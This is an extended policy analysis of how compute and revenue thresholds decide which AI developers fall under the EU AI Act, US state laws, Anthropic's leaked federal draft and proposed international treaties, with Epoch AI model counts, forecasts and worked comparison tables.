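On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of another federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

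Anthropic has confirmed that the draft is its own. A spokesperson said in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) that the bill "represents the proposals" in the company's Advanced AI Framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. The framework covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than 500 million dollars from AI or spend more than 1 billion dollars on AI research and development. It doesn't specify a period for either amount, but both are presumably annual.

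Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's argument that 10^25 is about one hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, so smaller developers would bear compliance costs that large laboratories can absorb more easily.

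Sacks has a good case on compute alone. At the prices used earlier to illustrate New York's cost test, 10^25 operations cost about 14 million dollars. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every two years, the cost falls to 7 million dollars after two years and 3.5 million after four, which many start-ups could afford.

But the framework's company test would exclude almost all of them. A start-up that spent 14 million dollars on a model and had 20 million dollars of revenue would be far below both limits, however cheap computing became. A falling cost of compute would extend the framework beyond the frontier, but only to larger companies, such as a software company with 600 million dollars of AI revenue that trains a mid-sized model for its own products.

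This reply works only if the bill contains the same company test and applies it to every duty. The second condition matters because the state laws apply their revenue test only to the heavier duties. Anthropic's statements are the best evidence that the bill kept the test. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But Cimino was defending the draft in general, and Anthropic does not appear to have answered Sacks directly on the compute threshold.

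The federal texts differ most in how they treat companies that are large in one respect and small in another. This table uses invented companies and yearly figures, and the last column assumes that Anthropic's bill follows its framework.

| Developer | California, SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $700 million of AI revenue, $300 million of AI spending | not covered | not covered | not covered | covered |
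| Model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million of revenue, $500 million of AI spending | basic duties | not covered | large developer | not covered |
| Model of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion of revenue ($100 million from AI), $200 million of AI spending | large developer | large developer | basic duties | not covered |

Lowering the compute threshold therefore doesn't make Anthropic's proposal broader in every case. The proposal would cover the first company, which the other three leave out, but not the second or third, because its company test applies from the start.

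Most of the criticism came from AI safety advocates, who, unlike Sacks, thought the draft did too little to regulate the companies it covered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Stanciuc notes that the draft's thresholds "mirror California's AI laws", referring to the harm that would justify blocking a model: more than 1 billion dollars of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. California's compute threshold, however, is ten times as high as the one in Anthropic's draft.

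By 20 October, Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on preemption of state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". It announced no change to the 10^25 threshold. As of early December 2026, it appears that no member of Congress has introduced the draft and that Anthropic has not published a revised text.

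## Which models and companies each threshold covers

No government appears to have published a list of the models above its threshold, so the available counts are outside estimates. The most detailed come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but might have reached it. It estimated that only two of the 33 were above 10^26.

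### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading developers, the top of public leaderboards and the most downloaded large models. It reviewed all the recent models of seven companies known to have enough chips to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find large models from lesser-known developers, it searched for test scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to exceed that amount.

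Some developers publish enough detail to calculate a model's training compute with the usual formulas. For many of the others, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve linking compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that usually goes with the new model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore easily have used 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, or 3.5 × 10^25.

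Epoch AI rates 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

Grok-3, from the developer xAI, is the firmest case of a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, at 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but its probable range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below the threshold. xAI's next model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, although leading developers had released many models since Grok 4 without disclosing their training compute.

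The 33 models differ from those that EU law regulates. They include some that developers have since withdrawn and one, Llama 4 Behemoth, that Meta was still training. Epoch AI also doesn't check whether a developer offers its model in the EU.

The website Tech Jacks Solutions has published conflicting counts of "notable models" above 10^25, attributing both to Epoch AI. Its *EU AI Act Systemic Risk* (2026) reported 12 in April 2026. Its *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported more than 30 on 2 May, and presented the difference as a surge in under two weeks with an unconfirmed cause.

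The surge almost certainly didn't happen, because Epoch AI had already counted 33 models a year earlier. The higher figure fits that count. The lower one may be a count of developers, since exactly 12 developers made the 33 models. *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that Epoch AI divides its database into overlapping groups, so the lower figure may instead come from a narrower part of the database. Neither figure is a good estimate for December 2026.

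### Forecasts through 2028

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A model is notable if it meets a criterion such as state-of-the-art performance, many citations or wide use. Fine-tuned versions don't count separately.

The projection starts from the largest training run of each future year, which depends on investment, chip prices and how long developers let a run continue. It then assumes that other models are distributed below that run roughly as in the past, with a few near the top and many far below, and counts how many pass each threshold. In the middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The number of models above 10^26 by 2027 would be only about 10 if investment levelled off, and about 80 in a boom.

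Another forecast from 2025, based on the same database, gave 90 percent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also projected that a fixed threshold would catch more new models every year, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 a year.

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP seems to be on course for that range. There were between 33 and 55 in mid-2025, so the number has to double or triple by the end of 2028 to reach the low end.

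The 10^26 forecasts are harder to check. Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models in July 2026, fewer than the 10 that Epoch AI had projected for the beginning of the year. The underlying trends suggest faster growth than that count implies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the projection assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

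Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. OpenAI needs much of that capacity to serve its users, but a training run of this size no longer takes up a large share of a leading developer's year. The public count of models this large is therefore probably low more because compute figures are missing than because few such models exist.

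If the compute used in the largest training run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. That would be 50 times the American threshold and 500 times the EU's. This is an extrapolation, and no developer has confirmed a run of that size.

### Which laws reach which developers

The table compares real models with the thresholds. Models are marked "covered" under EU law on the assumption that the developer offers the model in the EU and hasn't rebutted the presumption. The last column applies the test that the three state laws share, although New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until 2027.

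| Developer and model | Training compute | Annual revenue | EU AI Act | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative estimate) | about $47 billion (annualised estimate, June 2026) | covered | all duties, if the estimate is right |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | above $500 million with affiliates (estimate) | covered | all duties |
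| Amazon, Ergo | no known figure | more than $600 billion | uncertain | all duties if above 10^26 |
| Mistral, Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | probably below $500 million in 2025 (estimate) | covered | not covered |
| Mistral, Large 4 | no known figure | as above | uncertain | probably not covered |
| Z.ai, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 (estimate) | $104.8 million in 2025 | covered | not covered |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 6 × 10^24 (rough estimate) | above $200 million (annualised estimate, 2026) | probably not covered | not covered |
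| DeepSeek, V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 (estimate) | no known figure | not covered | not covered |

Anthropic's status doesn't really depend on Claude Opus 4, because the company has trained several generations of models since. Given its spending on computing, at least one of them has very likely passed 10^26 operations.

Amazon released Ergo's parameters on 1 December 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Whether the state laws cover Amazon depends only on compute. If they do, its retail and cloud revenue would put it in the upper tier.

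Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, The Next Web reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount, it would pass 10^25 operations with about 56 billion parameters active for each token, and 10^26 with about 560 billion. Other models of this size use a small fraction of their parameters at a time, so Large 4 is probably below 10^26 but could be on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

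Kimi K2.6 also has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The estimate in the table assumes it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, and it would have needed about 52 trillion to reach 10^25. DeepSeek published the figures needed to estimate V3's compute, which are 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Both companies have released newer models, which may well have used more compute.

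DeepSeek's founder also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund, which would make the fund an affiliate of DeepSeek under the state laws. If DeepSeek trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, its tier could depend on High-Flyer's fee revenue.

Only the EU covers models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 also leaves them out. Twenty-three of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a figure in mid-2025 are in this range. Their developers include Z.ai and Mistral, but also larger companies such as Nvidia, whose Nemotron-4 340B took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and the oil company Saudi Aramco, whose model took about 1.1 × 10^25.

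A second group of developers would train models with more than 10^26 operations but have less than 500 million dollars of revenue, so they would have only the basic duties under the state laws. No developer is publicly known to belong to this group. The most likely future members are independent Chinese start-ups and American laboratories funded by investment. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Large companies such as Alibaba would exceed the revenue threshold because of their other businesses, but Moonshot and Z.ai would not.

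The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax's first post-IPO earnings say* (2026) reports that revenue at Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew by 131.9% in 2025. At that growth rate, its revenue would be about $243 million in 2026 and $564 million in 2027. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations in 2026, the heavier duties would therefore start in January 2028.

### Objections to compute as a measure

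Heim and Koessler accepted that compute was a crude proxy for risk. Several later developments have made it cruder, though some count against the existing laws more than others.

Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Epoch AI checked its method of estimating training compute from test scores against models whose compute was known. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with more than four times its actual compute.

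The largest developers, however, also use efficient methods, and with more compute than small developers, so the models trained with the most compute tend to remain among the most capable. Compute therefore still identifies frontier models fairly well, but it is much less useful for marking a fixed level of danger.

Another objection is that developers are moving away from ever larger pre-training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that pre-training had helped regulation because it needed huge, visible resources and produced roughly predictable gains. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue that pattern, but OpenAI broke with it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer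 that OpenAI probably thought its large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the earlier version of Anthropic's model, at 3.6 × 10^25.

Developers now get much of the improvement in their models from reinforcement learning and from letting a model "reason" at length before it answers. On Epoch AI's combined index of test results, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

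The EU and the states count reinforcement learning towards the compute total, so it is less of a problem for their laws than it first seems. The real gap is that the laws don't count the computing a model does when it is used. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so a million tokens of work on a problem takes 2 × 10^17, or one five-hundred-millionth of the American threshold. That work may let the model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail, yet it would hardly change the total even if the law counted it. Only a test of what the model can do with generous computing would detect the improvement.

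Distillation further reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek took an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and trained it further on about 800,000 examples, produced largely by DeepSeek's own models. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several reasoning tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

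California's law and both versions of New York's mostly miss cases where a company distils someone else's model. In those cases, the usual reply, that a law covering the teacher model deals with the source of the distilled model's ability, is weak.

Developers also seldom publish their compute. Of the 33 models, Inflection-2 is the only one whose figure Epoch AI describes as directly reported by the developer. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates reported figures from estimated ones for the same reason. Readers of either source can't tell confidently which side of a threshold many models are on.

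A compute threshold can work even if developers keep their totals secret, because each developer knows its own total and a regulator can demand it. California, however, doesn't collect compute figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says compute also has a direct technical link to hardware, so regulators could connect these laws with rules for computing infrastructure.

A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. At first, this would make their models only slightly worse. An early study of scaling laws (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. By that relationship, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would have an error only about 0.5% higher.

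A developer that stays below a compute threshold falls further behind as its competitors use more compute. A rival with five times the compute has an error about 8% lower, and at present growth rates it would gain that lead in only a year. Staying below the threshold is therefore more attractive to companies that never meant to compete at the frontier. There is no public evidence that any developer has cut a training run short for legal reasons, although this would be easy to hide.

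The Center for Data Innovation proposes dropping fixed compute figures, which would answer most of these objections. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with industry on a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks a law addresses, and to update it over time. This would measure what matters for risk, but companies and regulators could not tell as early or as surely whether a model is covered as they can with a compute count.

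### Objections to revenue

A revenue test spares small firms, as intended. Safety paperwork that takes ten lawyers is a heavy burden for a company with $20 million in revenue, but not for Google. The test's weakness is that it also exempts developers that have ample resources but sell little.

Anthropic was once an example. According to Epoch AI, it spent $433 million on computing in 2023, when its revenue was far below $500 million. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At the price used earlier to illustrate New York's cost test, that sum would buy more than twenty training runs of 10^26 operations. There is no evidence that the company has done even one, but the revenue test would not cover it if it had.

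The test also fits public and non-profit laboratories poorly. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly two thirds of the EU threshold, and the project wasn't meant to earn anything. A government-funded state laboratory could use much more compute and still have no sales. Saudi Aramco is also largely state-owned, but its oil revenue would put it in the upper tier if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. The test therefore separates state-backed developers by whether their group sells something, which has little to do with how dangerous their models are.

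Revenue is also a weak guide to how many people use a model. At one point in July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, all came from Chinese companies (Fortune, 2026). Z.ai and MiniMax both had models in the top ten, and MiniMax had earned just $79 million in 2025. Models that are cheap or free to download can be widely used without bringing in much money.

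Defenders of the state laws can answer that low-revenue developers above 10^26 operations still have the basic duties. This compromise is reasonable for a start-up that has just crossed the threshold, but harder to justify for a laboratory with billions of dollars in the bank.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should regulate large developers as companies, much as banking law covers banks and not each loan separately. They rejected regulating either AI models or their uses, the two options considered in much of the earlier debate. A suitable trigger might be a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development.

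One argument for regulating the company is that many of the relevant risks don't come from a single model. Weak security can expose all of a company's models to theft. A developer may use an unreleased model in its own research, or combine several models in one system, none of which passes a threshold alone. Regulating the company also avoids the question of when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one. And total spending is less sensitive to changes in technique, because it rises whether a developer spends more on pre-training, reinforcement learning or generating data.

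A count of one model's training compute also leaves out most failed experiments, which can be a large part of a developer's work. Epoch AI compared the final training runs of MiniMax and Z.ai with their total research computing, using documents the companies published when they went public. MiniMax's figures fit the theory that companies following the leaders should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their computing into final runs, but Z.ai's don't. The relation between a company's research effort and its largest model can therefore vary a good deal, even between similar firms.

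That variation also counts against the proposal, because if spending doesn't indicate how large a model is, it can't indicate how capable it is either. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, at the level the leading closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A law that applied only to companies with billions in spending or revenue could miss a model like that, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Such a law could also cover a large company that spends heavily on AI for advertising or logistics but never trains a general-purpose model near the frontier.

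Accounting would need as much care as counting operations does now. Legislators would have to define what counts toward the threshold, as with the spending test in New York's RAISE Act 2.0, and decide how to treat partners that share the cost of one model. The rules on affiliates would matter even more than under the present laws, because a company could try to split its work between several firms.

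A proposal published by Lawfare in 2026 would take the company-based idea further by making all frontier developers members of a self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would have the force of law, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The law would still need a test of compute, spending or capability to define which developers are at the frontier.

The American state laws already combine a test of the model with a test of the company, so the choice between them is less stark than the debate suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach makes most sense for the upper tier, where the duties concern a company's security and how it handles risk generally. A company-wide test would not cover a small developer with a very capable model, so some test of the model itself has to remain.

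## How one treaty threshold would map onto the national laws

No international treaty has a compute threshold. The only binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the convention's text draws no line between risky general-purpose models and others. The UK wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to promote a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The UK does not appear to have proposed a threshold, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that it needs the support of the US and China. The thresholds proposed so far come from researchers and campaigners,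 and most are far lower than those in national law.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the most detailed draft. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop developers from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft has three thresholds:

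- **Above 10^22 operations**, a country must report a training run to an international body before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing.
- **Above 10^23 operations**, the draft bans post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- **Above 10^24 operations**, it bans all training, although the international body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

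Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. The ban would start below many existing models. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. They describe their figures as best guesses, but MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps all three figures.

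An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has two thresholds. Above 10^21 operations, each country would have to make developers follow safeguards such as security requirements and outside audits. Above 10^24, it would have to ban civilian and military AI systems completely, including their use and possession. Miotti's wording would have outlawed GPT-4, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models.

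Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that names no compute threshold and leaves AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set it, revise it and decide how to count compute. Developers above the threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. Governments would pause a model's development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues also list the thresholds in other proposals. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 operations, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25.

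Work published in 2026 has mostly built on these drafts. *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its plan for restraining AI on the MIRI draft. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar cap, with the NATO countries and China as members. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposals. The proposed bans start at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations, and the lower, regulated tiers start at 10^22 or 10^25.

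Most of these proposals would ban or license training, which the national laws do not do. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) summarises the three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU does not prohibit models for their size. A country that joined the MIRI agreement would therefore need a new prohibition, not just a different threshold in an existing law.

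A milder treaty could build on the existing laws by requiring each party to apply its full set of frontier AI duties to every developer above a threshold. In the American states, the full set now applies only to large frontier developers.

### The minimum-standard rule

A treaty like this would normally set a minimum, so each country could regulate more developers than the treaty required, but not fewer. For example, Article XI of Miotti's draft lets countries regulate systems below the treaty's thresholds, add requirements for systems above them, and use other criteria such as benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities.

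If the treaty and a national law count compute in the same way and the national law has no exemptions, the rule is simple:

national threshold ≤ treaty threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute would satisfy a treaty threshold of 10^26, because it covers every developer the treaty would. If the treaty threshold were 10^25, California's threshold of 10^26 would be too high, because it leaves out developers whose largest training runs fall between the two.

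A country with a low enough compute threshold still breaches the treaty if its law exempts a developer above the treaty threshold. The revenue test and New York's exemption for academic research at universities in the state both have this effect. A country could keep such an exemption only if the treaty allowed it.

### Five developers and four treaty thresholds

The effect of a treaty threshold depends on which developers it would add to each law. Take five invented ones:

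- a **conglomerate** with $50 billion of revenue, whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train
- a **start-up** with $300 million of revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26
- an **AI company** with $5 billion of revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26
- a **distiller** with $1 billion of revenue, which used 4 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on the outputs of another company's large one
- a **state laboratory** with no revenue and a model at 5 × 10^26.

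The table assumes that the four companies offer their models in the EU, California and New York, and that no provider has rebutted the EU's presumption. "States" means California and New York. "Outside" means the treaty would not require anyone to cover the developer, so existing national duties could continue unchanged.

| Developer | Covered now | Treaty at 10^24 | Treaty at 10^25 | Treaty at 10^26 | Treaty at 10^27 |
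|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate | EU: yes. States: no | EU: no change. States: lower threshold to 10^24 | EU: no change. States: lower threshold to 10^25 | Outside | Outside |
| Start-up | EU: yes. States: basic duties only | EU: no change. States: end revenue test | EU: no change. States: end revenue test | Outside |
| AI company | EU: yes. States: all duties | No change | No change | No change | Outside |
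| Distiller | EU: no. States: no | EU and states: lower threshold to 10^24 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| State laboratory | EU: only if it offers the model there. California: basic duties at most. New York: no, if it is a government body | EU: cover unreleased models. States: end revenue test and cover government bodies | Same changes as at 10^24 | Same changes as at 10^24 | Outside |

A treaty threshold of 10^24 operations would require the largest changes. The EU would have to lower its threshold tenfold and the states a hundredfold. At the prices used earlier to illustrate New York's cost test, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so the treaty would cover many universities and small firms. Apertus, the open model from two Swiss universities, took about six times as much compute as the threshold. The EU could designate the distiller's model instead of lowering its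 threshold, but it would have to find and designate every other model between 10^24 and 10^25.

A treaty threshold of 10^25 FLOP would match the EU's. The states would have to lower theirs tenfold, which would bring most models with public compute estimates under their laws.

A threshold of 10^26 looks like the easiest compromise, because the US states already use it and the EU's threshold is stricter. But the state laws would still impose too few duties on the start-up, and the state-run laboratory could remain outside all three laws. On paper, South Korea's rules would fit this treaty better than California's, since its decree has the same compute threshold and apparently no revenue test.

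None of the five developers would be above a treaty threshold of 10^27 operations, which is about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The compute thresholds in all three laws are low enough to cover any model above the treaty threshold. However, the states would still breach the treaty if a laboratory with $300 million of revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations and their laws imposed only the basic duties on it.

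The state laboratory is the hardest case because the obstacle is mainly the scope of the laws rather than compute. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's law excludes government bodies. California's doesn't expressly exclude them, but a US state generally can't regulate a federal laboratory and would struggle to enforce anything against a foreign government. Both Miotti's draft and the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues would include military models. If a treaty left out state laboratories, a government could move its most advanced work into one.

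### Differences that remain when the numbers agree

Suppose the treaty and the EU both use a threshold of 10^25, and the treaty covers every developer above it. A provider with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 persuades the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced, so the provider's EU duties for that model end. The EU then covers fewer developers than the treaty requires, even though the thresholds are the same.

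The treaty could solve this by allowing rebuttals, with a common standard of evidence so that one country doesn't accept arguments that another would reject. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty might accommodate rebuttals most easily, because it treats compute as an initial filter and would let safety institutes add other measures. Setting the treaty threshold above the EU's would also help. If it were 10^26, the EU could keep accepting rebuttals for models between 10^25 and 10^26 without breaching the treaty. It would have to refuse them only above 10^26, where a provider has a weaker case.

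#### What counts as training

The EU counts compute used to generate private training data, and California probably does not. A treaty that set its threshold at 10^26 operations and used the EU's method would cover a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 for generating such data, but California's law probably would not.

A country could keep its own counting method by lowering its number. If its method leaves out at most a share *s* of the compute that the treaty counts, then:

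national threshold ≤ (1 − *s*) × treaty threshold

In the example, *s* is 3/11, or about 27 percent, so California would need a threshold of about 7.3 × 10^25. But the share varies between developers and will probably change as training methods do, so a common counting method would be more reliable.

The treaty drafts would add further differences. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. This seems to leave out generating synthetic data, which the EU counts. It includes large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters, though the EU would often exclude these as experiments. The draft also applies its limits to each run, while the national laws add up all the training of a model. Under a literal reading, a developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 operations and then carry out ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22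 each. Every run would be below its limit, but the total would be 1.8 × 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each run, however, so they could stop the developer by refusing.

The compute count also depends on numerical precision. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and operations on shorter numbers are faster but less exact. The EU counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues would use either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run with 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24 under their draft, which makes it illegal, but as 6 × 10^23 under the EU's method. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, so a literal reading of that definition would exclude much of that training.

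A developer can also train one model in more than one country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the jurisdictions it examined checks independently whether a developer has avoided a threshold by splitting a training run across reporting boundaries. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations in each of two countries, each government might see fewer than 10^26 operations, although the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. The treaty would have to require both governments to count all the compute used to train the model and to share their figures.

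#### Modified models

The laws disagree most about companies that modify a model. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 2 × 10^23:

- Under the EU guidelines, the company has no duties as the provider of a new model, because it used far less than a third of the original compute.
- In California and New York, it is a frontier developer if the law counts the original developer's compute, and has no duties if the law counts only its own.
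- Under the MIRI draft, the extra training is illegal because it exceeds 10^23 operations.
- Under Miotti's draft, the company could not legally possess the original model.

A treaty that used only the words "developer" and "training" would leave each country to choose between these answers. The treaty would also have to specify which country is responsible when the two companies are in different places. If a company in France trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a company in California adds 6 × 10^25, the final model's total is 1.5 × 10^26. The EU covers both companies, provided they offer their models there. But if California counts only the second company's compute, the United States would not cover the final model's developer, even though a treaty threshold of 10^26 would require it to.

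The one-third rule is a reasonable starting point for a treaty because it spares companies that make small changes. But the treaty would also need to cover any company whose own training takes a model across the threshold, even if it used less than a third of the original compute. Otherwise several companies could each add a little compute until the model crossed the threshold, and none of them would be responsible for it.

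#### The moment a developer comes under the law

The MIRI draft would apply before a training run begins. California's definition applies once training starts, although most duties concern a model that has already passed 10^26 operations. In the EU, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training, but the Act applies only if the provider places the model on the market.

These differences matter for models that developers do not release. A company in Germany that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and used it only for its own research would probably have no duties under the AI Act. A company in California that did the same would be a frontier developer. A treaty concerned with theft or loss of control during development would have to cover both companies, so the EU would need to extend its law to unreleased models. If the treaty dealt only with risks to the public from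 released models, the existing EU rule would be enough.

#### The revenue test

The revenue test conflicts with a minimum standard unless the treaty permits the test, because it exempts developers from some duties for a reason unrelated to their models. Changing the compute threshold cannot fix this. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^24 operations but kept the revenue test, a start-up with revenue below the limit would still have only the basic duties.

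Permitting a revenue test in a treaty would create problems that California doesn't have. If the threshold were a fixed sum in dollars, movements in exchange rates would change which developers it covered. More seriously, governments that fund AI development directly could keep their laboratories' revenue at zero. The United States would then have to apply the heavier duties to a company with $5 billion of revenue, while another country could legally exempt a state laboratory with a larger model.

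A treaty could still require less of small companies. For example, every developer above the threshold might have to report incidents, but only those with ample resources would need an outside audit. California's two tiers would fit this approach if the treaty measured resources by spending as well as revenue, so that a well-funded laboratory with no sales would also need an audit.

### Four ways to draft the threshold

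#### One number

A single number is the easiest rule to understand and negotiate. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over what qualitative wording means, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They also cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which set limits so low that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships. A treaty threshold could therefore be set below levels developers have already reached.

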